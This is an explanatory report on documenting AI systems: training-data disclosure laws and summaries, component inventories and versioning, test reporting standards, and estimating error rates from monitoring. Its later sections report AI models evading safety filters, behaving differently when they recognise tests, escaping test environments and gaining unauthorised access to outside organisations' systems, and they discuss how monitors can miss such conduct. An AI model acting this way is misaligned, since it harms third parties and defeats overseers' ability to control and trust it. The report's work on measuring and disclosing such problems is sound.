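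xAI appealed. In its opening brief, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports, it argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which isn't enough. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, and one judge asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the duty to publish remains in force meanwhile. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling could also undo other disclosure laws.

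### Two billion tokens in ten trillion

Suppose the company that trained the model inside the claims assistant used 10 trillion tokens of text, 2 billion of them from insurance documents (both figures are invented). The insurance documents would make up 0.02% of the corpus, but would still be equivalent to 4 million letters of 500 tokens each.

The EU form treats the documents differently depending on how the company got them. If insurers licensed them, the company only has to answer yes to the question about licences and select "text". If they came from a data broker the public doesn't know about, a general description such as "business correspondence containing personal data" would probably be enough. If they were a public dataset, the company would have to name it only if all the company's public text came to less than about 67 billion tokens, which is unlikely for a corpus of this size.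 In California, the company could write "licensed commercial documents" and confirm that its data includes personal information, as almost any large corpus does.

All of these answers are accurate, but none mentions insurance. An insurer couldn't tell from them whether the training data included claims like its own, or the same claims it planned to test the assistant on, and a claimant couldn't tell whether her medical history might be included.

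A source's size is also a poor guide to its influence. The insurance documents would make up about 0.2% of the tokens used in training if the company repeated them ten times, but half of a final stage of 4 billion tokens if it saved them for that stage. The company would do better to choose which sources to name by their bearing on the product. A sentence such as "The training data included about 2 billion tokens of claim letters licensed from insurers, used in the final stage" would give the insurer most of what it needs without identifying any supplier. The same test would apply to sources with sensitive personal data, however small.

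### Scores for published summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's method, which breaks the form into 242 questions. An evaluator scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the score by a weight. The weights run from 1 to 25, according to the lab's methodology page, *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework* (2026). For example, the format of a date has a weight of 1, and the provider's name has a weight of 5.

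The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension, and measures whether readers can act on the information. Optional fields count, to reward providers who go beyond the minimum, but fields that don't apply to a model are left out of its score. One researcher scored each summary and another verified the result. They recorded no disagreements, but this would be more reassuring if they had scored the summaries separately.

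In January 2026, the researchers found four summaries and one document that resembled a summary.

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

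Microsoft hadn't labelled its document as the legally required summary, but the researchers graded it because readers might take it for one. In the document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bielik lost points because it referred readers to outside papers for its list of public datasets. Bria did well partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data.

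The researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. A month earlier, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) had criticised OpenAI and Google for giving only very brief descriptions of training data in their model cards.

The threat of fines probably got providers to publish more summaries once enforcement began. By August 7, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab believed that another 20 models should have had one. Average scores were mostly a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most of the summaries were too general for anyone to act on.

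The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form. The lab assumes that the answers are true unless the summary contradicts itself, so a complete and consistent but false summary could get an A. The overall scores also depend on how the section scores are combined. Blankvoort and colleagues describe averaging them, which would give SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness, a C+. The published 86% fits better with the method described on the lab's methodology page, which is to divide the total points by the maximum possible, so that sections with more heavily weighted questions count for more.

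### Trade secrets and copyright

xAI's complaint, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, argues that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Its later brief adds that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. There is something to this. Finding out which sources improve a model can take many expensive experiments, and a rival with the list could skip them.

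The trade secret argument is much stronger against requiring a full list with proportions than against requiring a summary. California's lawyers point out that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The European Commission tried to protect secrets by varying how much detail it requires. It doesn't require the exact mix of data, and it requires the least about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about it from their contracts. That reasoning works for a publisher that licenses its own books, but not for the claimants, who wrote about their injuries in the letters and were never party to the insurer's deal.

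Developers may fear copyright holders more than rivals. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that in November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits alleging that the companies behind Grok had trained it on pirated books. A published list of datasets would make such suits easier to bring. As long as the law on training is unsettled, even a developer that thinks it acted lawfully has a reason to disclose few datasets.

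But the EU summary exists partly to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so this objection is to the law's purpose rather than to the form. Secrecy also gives the most protection to the developers with the worst data, and it can hide problems besides copyright. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief supporting California, in which AI researchers argue that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", meaning that questions from a test were in the training data.

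A broad public summary wouldn't reveal contamination either. As a compromise, a reviewer bound to confidentiality could see the complete list and publish only whether the summary is accurate and what kinds of material it omits. That would meet most of the trade-secret objection. It would do less to ease the developer's legal concerns, since a plaintiff might ask a court for the reviewer's notes. It also wouldn't tell an author whether her book was in the data.

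### Checking claims about training data

A reviewer without access to the training data can look for traces of it in the model. The simplest test is to give the model the opening of a letter and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A long, distinctive match is strong evidence that the letter was in the training data, although the copy may have come from somewhere other than the suspected source. If the model fails to reproduce the letter, that is only weak evidence that the letter was absent, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data.

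Another test compares how well the model predicts the disputed letters with how well it predicts similar letters that it can't have seen. Suitable letters are hard to find. The model can't have seen letters written after the training run, but it may predict them less accurately simply because policies and events have changed.

An insurer can get better evidence of whether a developer trained a model on its letters if it prepares before handing them over. It generates 1,000 random strings of characters, hides one chosen at random in the letters and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model never trained on the letters, the hidden string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. The developer may still have used the letters if the hidden string doesn't rank first, since a filter could have removed it.

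A reviewer with access to the stored data can search all of it, which is the only good way to check a claim that something is absent. Sampling takes less work but can easily miss small sources. If the reviewer draws 10,000 equally long passages at random from the 10 trillion tokens, about two should come from the insurance documents, and there is a 14% chance that none will. With 25,000 passages, that chance falls below 1%.

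The reviewer also has to know that the stored data is what the model trained on. Amironesei and Dunietz's dataset profile has an optional field for a signed list of hashes, which can show that the files haven't changed since someone signed the list, but not that the developer trained on those files and no others. To test that, the reviewer could take a saved copy of the model from partway through training, rerun the next stretch with the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, and it covers only the stretches that the reviewer reruns. The two copies may also differ slightly because of hardware, so a small amount of undisclosed data could go undetected.

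None of these methods can show whether the developer had the right to use the data. A letter affects the model in the same way whether or not the claimant agreed to its use. To check the rights, the reviewer needs the contracts and consent forms, and may have to phone a few of the insurers.

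## Recording components and changes

An insurer that buys the claims assistant gets a model and several other components. Before the model receives a claim, software turns the scanned pages into text and looks up the policy. After the model writes a summary, a filter may remove part of it. Suppose the model omits an exclusion clause in 1% of summaries when it has the full text, and the scanning software loses the page with the exclusions in 2% of claims (all figures and details about the assistant are invented). The assistant then omits an exclusion in about 3% of summaries. A model card that gives 1% would be correct about the model, but a handler who relied on it would expect only a third of the omissions that occur.

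Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, describe a real case in which an online retailer was developing software to recommend clothing sizes. One component, a model that traces customers' outlines in photos, did slightly worse on some body shapes. Even on the body shape where it did worst, its average error was smaller than a trained person's typical measuring error. But later components can amplify a small error, so Lucaj and colleagues advise also testing the whole system on different body shapes.

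Other components can also make a product better than its model, for example if a reviewer catches omissions before the handler sees them.

### Seven components

For each component that can change a summary, the developer should record who supplies it, which version is running, what it does, what it depends on and what faults it has. The record for the claims assistant might look like this:

| Component and function | Supplier | What identifies the version | Depends on | Known fault |
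|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: writes the summary | Outside company | Version number and a hash of the file | No other component | Confuses people who share a surname |
| Fine-tuning: further training that adapts the model to claims | Developer | Date of the training run and version of the data | Base model, claim letters | Saw few handwritten letters |
| System instructions: tell the model what to include | Developer | Revision number and full text | Fine-tuned model | Don't mention exclusions in tables |
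| Filter: removes violent text | Outside company | Version number and settings | Wording of the summary | Removes details of assaults |
| Retrieval source: policies that the system looks up | Insurer | Date of each upload | Search software | Some policies lack recent amendments |
| Tool: turns scanned pages into text | Outside company | Version number and settings | Quality of the scans | Misreads faint digits |
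| Human reviewers: check summaries that the system marks as doubtful | Developer | Date of their written guidelines | The rule for marking summaries | Seldom open the full policy |

The system instructions need a version number as much as the model does. An engineer can change every summary by editing one sentence, and nobody can reproduce the earlier behaviour unless the developer keeps the old text.

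Human reviewers belong in the record because test results may depend on them. If the developer tells them to check half as many summaries, more omissions will reach the handlers even though the software hasn't changed.

### AI bills of materials

Manufacturers use a bill of materials to list a product's parts. A software bill of materials does the same for software, and can also list the parts of each part. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* calls it a "nested inventory". When someone finds a security flaw in a widely used piece of code, a company with these inventories can search them for the products that contain that code.

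An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the inventory. It is a machine-readable file that gives each component an entry with a unique identifier and labelled fields such as supplier and version. Entries refer to one another by identifier, so a program can trace everything a product depends on or find every product that uses a faulty component.

The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation, and its current formal standard is Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) gives an entry for Qwen-7B, a language model. The entry lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face, which hosts the files, as the supplier. Developers don't always number models the way they number software, so the version is a 40-character code that identifies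 one exact state of the files. The entry also links to the model card.

A model's name alone can be ambiguous. The guide mentions a repository that holds several compressed copies of Qwen3-8B and recommends giving each copy its own identifier. Compression can affect a model's answers, so test results for one copy may not apply to another.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has an AI profile with fields for the type of model, its limitations, its energy use and how an application uses it. Datasets have a separate profile. SPDX also labels the relationships between entries, for example to show that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the new version has 76 types of relationship, up from 59. SPDX (2026) released version 3.1 for testing in January and warned that some features might change. It had not announced a final version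 by early September.

An entry for the assistant's base model might read, in words:

> The base model is Model B, version 2.3. Company X made it and cloud company Y supplies it. The developer has recorded a hash of the file. The model writes the summaries, and the fine-tuning and the system instructions depend on it. It sometimes confuses people who share a surname. The developer's published omission rate of 3.1% applies only to this version.

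Most of this fits the standard fields. For the last sentence, the developer could add a field of its own, which CycloneDX permits.

A bill of materials is an inventory of what is in a product, and it doesn't show how well the product works. The areas it typically covers, according to the CycloneDX guide, include datasets and templates for instructions, but not the people who check the output. In May 2026, the G7 published minimum elements for AI bills of materials, written by its members' cybersecurity agencies and the European Commission (G7, 2026). The agencies consider an inventory "not sufficient" for security by itself and want companies to connect it to tools that look for vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

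CycloneDX plans to extend its format in version 2.0, which is due in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. A file will be able to record what an AI agent may do, where it needs a person's approval, and what it has actually done. Each finding will include its evidence and the name of whoever made it, so a supplier's conclusion can appear next to an auditor's. This would be useful for the claims assistant if someone paid an auditor to examine it.

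### The TechOps templates

A bill of materials has little room for explanation. TechOps, a set of three open-source templates for datasets, models and applications, also covers the reasoning and test results. Lucaj and colleagues designed the templates to meet the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act.

The people responsible for a dataset or model fill in its template, and they don't need to know every product that will use it. The application template covers how the components fit together, where the system runs, who oversees it, and what happens after an incident. It refers to the model and dataset documents instead of repeating them. Those documents don't have to refer back to the application, but developers who use a dataset or model are encouraged to add themselves to its "Known Usages" list. If they don't, the owner of a faulty dataset may not know whom to warn.

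Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers, to improve the templates. Eight worried about keeping the same information in several places, so the application template now marks in colour what to take from the other two. Seven thought the templates might overwhelm someone working on a single task. Developers would mainly record what their tools could log automatically, which is a good reason to generate the component list with the same software that builds each release.

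The templates are more practical than most, but the evidence for them is thin. Lucaj and colleagues filled them in for a dataset, a model and a construction-safety system. They say the resulting documentation is sufficient to certify compliance with the AI Act, but they don't report any attempt to certify a system with it. They acknowledge that such thorough documentation takes a lot of time and may be hard to maintain.

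### The dispute over whole systems

NIST's draft standard has no equivalent of the application template. In its 2025 outline, NIST acknowledged "substantial interest" in documentation for whole systems but left systems out because they raise many further questions, such as how several models interact, and because researchers and companies have less experience documenting them. In the 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz also found no principled basis for including some of the components that people often treat as part of a model, such as filters on its output, while leaving out others.

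The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, objected to the outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. CDT also said it had found multiple research frameworks for documenting systems.

NIST's view of the research is reasonable. Few of the frameworks that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed came with evidence about their use, and Bogen directs CDT's own AI Governance Lab. However, their review included frameworks for datasets and models, which NIST did consider ready to standardise. CDT and NIST differ little in practice. CDT asked NIST to recognise the importance of system documentation and commit to future work on it, and the outline had already called such documentation a "natural future extension".

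In the meantime, NIST could at least recommend a list of components with their versions. This requires little new research, since bills of materials already contain one. The list could include any component whose replacement might change the output. Developers can add the list without waiting for NIST, because the draft allows them to add their own top-level fields.

### Versions and retesting

Every test result should identify the release it describes. Oddly, NIST's default model profile requires a version number for the document but only recommends one for the model, and only if outsiders can use the model. The document must still contain enough information to identify the model. The profile recommends a policy on how the developer tracks changes, and a log of the changes is optional.

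The developer of the claims assistant should give each combination of components its own release number, even if only the instructions have changed. Every summary should show the number, because an insurer can't tell whether a result applies to its product without knowing which release it has.

CDT also asked NIST for guidance on how often to update documentation. The events listed in each limitation entry are a better guide to when to update test results than fixed intervals, but they require different amounts of testing. A new base model, new fine-tuning or new instructions could affect any summary, so the developer should repeat every test whose result it publishes. If the scanning software changes, the developer should run new tests on scanned claims. If one insurer rewrites its policies, the developer can test only that insurer's claims. Changing a button's colour requires no test, but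 the developer should record who decided that none was needed.

Repeating every test after every edit would be expensive, so a team under pressure may settle for a quick check. A check of 200 claims would catch a serious breakdown but could easily miss a moderate one. At an omission rate of 3.1%, about 6 of the 200 summaries would lack an exclusion. If the rate rose to 5%, about 10 would, but an unchanged rate would also produce 10 or more about one time in ten. The developer can use the quick check to stop a bad release early but needs the full test before publishing a new rate.

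Old documents should remain available. Amironesei and Dunietz only ask organisations to consider whether and how to keep them. Lucaj and colleagues treat each version as immutable, so that people can reconstruct past results. Their stricter rule suits insurance better, because if a claimant disputes a payment from March, the insurer needs to know what the developer had disclosed about the release in use at the time. The developer should therefore mark old documents as superseded, with the dates they applied, and publish any correction as a new version.

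### An outdated error rate

The published omission rate of 3.1% comes from the September test of version 4. Suppose that on October 12 the developer switches to a cheaper base model, repeats the fine-tuning and releases version 5. The engineers don't tell the person who maintains the public page, which still gives 3.1%.

A dependency record would catch this if it linked each published statement to the components tested to produce it. The record would link the omission rate to version 2.3 of Model B, a particular fine-tuning run, revision 41 of the instructions and the scanning software. When the developer builds version 5, a program compares the new components with those in the record. The base model and the fine-tuning run no longer match, so the program flags the omission rate and every other result that depends on either of them. The developer can set the program to block the release until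 someone has dealt with each flag.

The flag means the developer has no evidence about the rate for version 5, which might be higher or lower. Until the developer repeats the test, the page could read: "We measured an omission rate of 3.1% on version 4. We have not yet tested version 5, which uses a different base model."

Suppose the developer then tests version 5 and finds 118 omissions in 2,000 claims, or 5.9%, with a 95% interval of about 4.9% to 7.0%. Insurers would run about 230,000 sessions in three weeks. If the old figure had stayed on the page for that long, and all of those sessions involved claims like the ones in the test, about 6,400 more summaries would have lacked an exclusion than readers would have expected from the page.

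The comparison doesn't work if a component changes but its version number stays the same. This could happen if the developer uses the base model over the internet, because it then has no file to hash and has to trust the supplier's label. The developer should ask for a fixed version instead of "latest" and use the contract to require the supplier to announce changes. It can also run the same 200 claims through the assistant every week to check for unannounced changes. A model may summarise the same claim differently each time, so the developer should compare the number of omissions rather than the exact wording.

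## Recording how the system behaves

A developer learns how its system behaves by testing it before release and monitoring it in use. The developer chooses the test cases, usually knows the right answers, and can run the same cases on every version, but real claims may be messier than the test cases. Monitoring covers real claims, but nobody has worked out in advance what each summary should contain, so the developer needs a detector. This is usually another model that reads each session and flags any that seem to contain a problem.

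Readers need seven pieces of information about either kind of result. For the claims assistant, whose details and figures are again all invented, the record might contain these:

| What to record | Test before release | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The summary omits an exclusion clause | The summary reports a denial as an admission |
| Period and version | September 2026, version 4 | July to September 2026, version 3 |
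| Number of cases | 2,000 claims, 62 omissions | 1,000,000 sessions, 1,500 flags |
| Coverage | Typed English claims under policies with an exclusion clause | All sessions |
| Detector's error rates | Not measured; the handlers who compared summaries with papers may have missed some omissions | Catches 60% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other sessions |
| Checked by hand | All 2,000 claims | 300 of the flagged sessions, chosen at random |
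| Action | Told insurers' staff to read the policy's exclusions | Corrected the confirmed errors and told the insurers |

The definition of the behaviour should be precise enough that two people would count the same cases. For example, it should specify whether "the claimant did not dispute fault" counts as an admission. If a developer reports "serious errors" without defining the term, it can decide which errors are serious after seeing them.

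### Standards for reporting tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed standard for reporting test results. The standard is for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, how the testers got the model to perform, the scores, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for giving all the detail. Most of the criteria would suit a test of insurance summaries equally well.

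*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a form with 27 questions about the test itself: who made it and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. Many model cards can refer to the same factsheet because it describes the test rather than one model's result.

| What readers need | STREAM | Eval Factsheets |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Capability, threat and an example question with its answer | Capabilities and properties tested |
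| Period and version | Exact version of the model | Release date of the test |
| Number of cases | Number of questions and of runs | Size of the test set |
| Coverage | How the testers chose the questions, if they shortened the test | Sources of the data and known gaps |
| Detector's error rates | Agreement between human graders; whether anyone compared an automatic grader with people or other graders | Type of judge, its agreement with people, its sensitivity to wording |
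| Checked by hand | Who the human graders were and how they worked | Human judges, if any, and how the makers validated the test |
| Action | Conclusions about risk, disagreements, and time allowed for interpretation before release | Nothing |

STREAM is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular result. It covers which safeguards were active during the test. This matters because a model tested with its filters on can look safer than it would if someone bypassed them. But STREAM has no criterion for what the developer changed in response to a result, which an insurer would probably ask about next.

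STREAM's best feature may be that evaluators have to state what a score would show, and whether they decided this before running the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, the evaluators register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks a skill. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has the skill and would require further testing. Before testing version 4, the claims developer could commit to delaying it if it omitted more than 5% of exclusions, because a limit chosen after seeing the 3.1% result would mean much less.

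The two standards differ on where the information should be. Bordes and colleagues want developers to refer to a shared factsheet, but STREAM gives no credit for anything outside the report, even if it is in the paper that introduced the test. STREAM's rule is better for the few facts that could change how a reader understands the result, such as the number of cases and the grader's error rate, but the rest can go in a factsheet.

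Neither form guarantees a good test or a correct description. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to notice the flaws. Bordes and colleagues' own factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, gives its size as 80 questions but describes its design as a continuous arena with periodic updates. That description fits Chatbot Arena, which the same factsheet lists as a separate benchmark.

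There is less guidance on monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance, and large-scale effects on society. The claims assistant's detector covers only part of the first category. The developer would also want to know how often handlers open the claim papers. That belongs under human interaction, which Rao and colleagues suspect is underexplored.

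The report catalogues problems but doesn't tell developers how to report results. Workshop participants described a lack of standards and said it was often unclear what to monitor. One called recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Uncertainty matters most when the behaviour is rare. Developers often report a detector's rate of agreement with people, which can be misleading. If the assistant reports a denial as an admission in 1 session in 1,000, a detector that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human checker 99.9% of the time.

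Two other rates are more informative. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of sessions with the behaviour that the detector flags. Specificity, *Sp*, is the share of sessions without the behaviour that it correctly leaves alone. If *π* is the true share of sessions with the behaviour, the share of all sessions that the detector flags, *q*, is made up of real cases and false alarms:

$$q = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

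Solving for *π* gives the true prevalence:

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for errors in medical tests. It requires a detector that does better than chance, meaning that *Se* and *Sp* add up to more than 1.

For the claims assistant, *q* is 0.15%, *Se* is 60% and *Sp* is 99.9%. The formula gives 0.0005 divided by 0.599, so about 835 of the 1,000,000 sessions contain the error. The detector catches about 501 of these and misses 334. The other 999 flags are false alarms.

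If *Sp* were 99.85%, the top of the fraction would be zero. The same 1,500 flags would then be consistent with no errors, because the detector would produce that many false alarms in a million clean sessions. At 99.8%, the formula would give a negative number, which would suggest that the developer had overestimated the false-alarm rate.

Whether the assistant appears to have a problem therefore depends on a difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity, and few developers could measure specificity that precisely. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.025 percentage points, the developer would have to run the detector on about 60,000 sessions known to be free of the error.

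Checking the flags takes much less work. Suppose claims handlers read 300 of the 1,500 flagged sessions, chosen at random, and confirm the error in 100. About a third of all the flags, or 500, are then correct. Dividing 500 by the sensitivity of 60% gives about 830 affected sessions, and the developer doesn't need to know the specificity.

The developer still needs to measure the detector's sensitivity. It could alter 200 correct summaries so that each turns a denial into an admission, then count how many the detector flags. If the detector flags 120, its sensitivity on those summaries is 60%. With samples of these sizes, the total could plausibly be from about 700 to 1,000. That range assumes planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, but they may well be easier.

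People can also read sessions that the detector didn't flag. Suppose they read 3,000, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate among unflagged sessions were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. The developer can rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after finding no errors in *n* cases is 3/*n*, so finding no omissions in 30 handwritten claims didn't rule out a rate of nearly 10%.

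Across nearly a million unflagged sessions, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean almost 1,000 missed errors. In this example, the detector missed about 334, so a sample of 3,000 sessions would contain one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. If the sample contained none, it would be accurate to record "We found no errors in 3,000 unflagged sessions, so the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000", but not "The detector missed nothing".

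### Coverage

These estimates apply only to the sessions that the detector examined. Suppose two large insurers forbid the developer to read their claims, which leaves 600,000 of the 1,000,000 sessions. At the same rate, about 500 of the 600,000 contain the error. The developer has no estimate for the other 400,000, which may include more handwritten letters or longer files. If it had picked 600,000 sessions at random from all insurers, it could apply the rate to the rest with a small margin of error. The record should include how the developer selected the sessions as well as the percentage.

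Random samples often miss very rare events. If the assistant put one claimant's medical history into another claimant's summary five times in a quarter, a random 1% sample would have about a 5% chance of including any of the five.

Gaps in coverage also tend to follow how a company is organised, since customers, contractors, staff and training runs may each use different software. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these filters didn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside reviewers can help look for such gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, which aimed partly to estimate how much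 of the agents' activity the company monitored.

A single percentage for monitoring coverage can hide gaps, so developers should report coverage separately for each kind of use. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports extending its monitoring to "most other forms" of its internal use of AI agents. A list of the forms still not monitored would be more useful, although the company might reasonably share it only with a reviewer.

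How common a behaviour appears also depends on whether it is counted per completion or per task. A completion is one response from a model, and an agent may need hundreds to finish a task. If each task took 200 completions, a behaviour that occurred in 1 completion in 10,000 could affect as many as 1 task in 50.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Both companies now put monitoring results in their system cards, but their headline figures aren't comparable.

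| Model | Result | What readers need to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Number and share of completions monitored; the monitor's sensitivity |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same upper limit of 0.01% for unwanted behaviour in monitored completions | The same, and whether the monitor and the definitions had changed |
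| GPT-6 Astra | About half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with over 54,000 tasks | Number of flags, the share confirmed by people, and the monitor's sensitivity for each model |

Anthropic describes the rate for Opus 5 as comparable to that of an earlier model, Mythos 5. An upper limit of 0.01% can't show this by itself, because both models could stay below it even if one misbehaved ten times as often as the other. Among 100 million completions, the limit would allow almost 10,000 cases. Anthropic also reports that monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Here too, a reader needs to know how many such cases the monitor would have caught.

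Anthropic also disclosed an incident involving Mythos 5.1 that was observed by an outside partner, not supplied by its own monitoring. The model exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Including problems found by outsiders is good practice because they show where the developer's own methods fall short.

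The simulation for Astra used tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. This is a sensible compromise between an artificial test and live monitoring, since the tasks are realistic and both models can attempt the same ones. But OpenAI reports that Astra has lower monitorability than Sol, meaning that a monitor can less easily tell what it is doing. If a monitor caught 60% of Sol's misbehaviour and 30% of Astra's (invented figures), Astra would receive about half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often. The halved count doesn't rule this out, though OpenAI may have good evidence that it didn't happen.

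OpenAI is clearer about which uses of Astra it monitors. It monitors all use by outside customers in which the model can use tools, but not ordinary conversations, where the model can do less on its own.

Anthropic puts much of its detail outside its system cards. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate sections on its internal monitoring, its tests of the monitors and their important limitations. A reader may therefore have to consult a 186-page document to interpret a percentage in a system card. The system card could repeat the monitor's sensitivity and coverage beside the percentage in one sentence.

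Another weakness of tests before release is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic measures this by examining a model's internal activity during automated tests. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's method linked the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the system card barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

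The criticism seems fair, because the size of the effect matters more than how common it is. Suppose a model misbehaved in 1% of test transcripts, but never in the 43% where it acted on a suspicion that it was being tested. Its rate in the remaining transcripts would be about 1.8%. That correction is modest, but it could be much larger if the model mostly recognised the tests that gave it the best opportunities to misbehave. Developers could report results separately for transcripts with and without signs of awareness, and compare both with results from real use.

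Readers also need to know which product a result describes. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A test of Mythos may therefore describe that model well but overstate how often Fable would help an attacker.

### Incident records

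Rare, serious events need their own records because rates describe them poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured.

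Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a review of about 141,000 transcripts that missed an incident. In August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff came across another set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

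Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search worked, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four may also have been unusually alike, since they all happened in tests built by the same partner. Planting varied, invented incidents among the transcripts would have been a better test of the search.

The first disclosure left out what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and US Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic for these details in a follow-up letter. Even a careful reader like Zvi Mowshowitz misunderstood the number. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, but Anthropic had counted the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained access.

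An incident record for the claims assistant should include the date of the error and the date somebody noticed it, because the gap shows how long an error can go undetected. It should also include the assistant's version, the wording of the summary and of the original papers, the cause of the error, and its effect on the claimant. The record should also state whom the developer told, what the developer changed, and how the developer searched for similar cases.

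The record should identify who noticed each error. Suppose policyholders' complaints lead the developer to 20 summaries that reported a denial as an admission, and the detector had flagged only 5 of them. Complaints aren't a random sample of errors, but a detection rate of 25% would be a good reason to doubt the detector's measured sensitivity of 60%.

Developers should decide in advance what counts as an incident. Rao and colleagues note that public incident databases use different criteria, and one workshop participant complained that the incidents people monitor depend on news coverage. The claims developer could count any reversed denial that reached a handler, including those the handler caught before paying or refusing the claim. These near misses reveal the same fault as errors that cost somebody money. The law may separately require the developer to report some incidents to the authorities.

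The record should also include specific details of follow-up, including unfinished work, because they are more informative than a statement that the company had "addressed the issue". For example, after its incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier to monitor them. It reported that most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a newer classifier.

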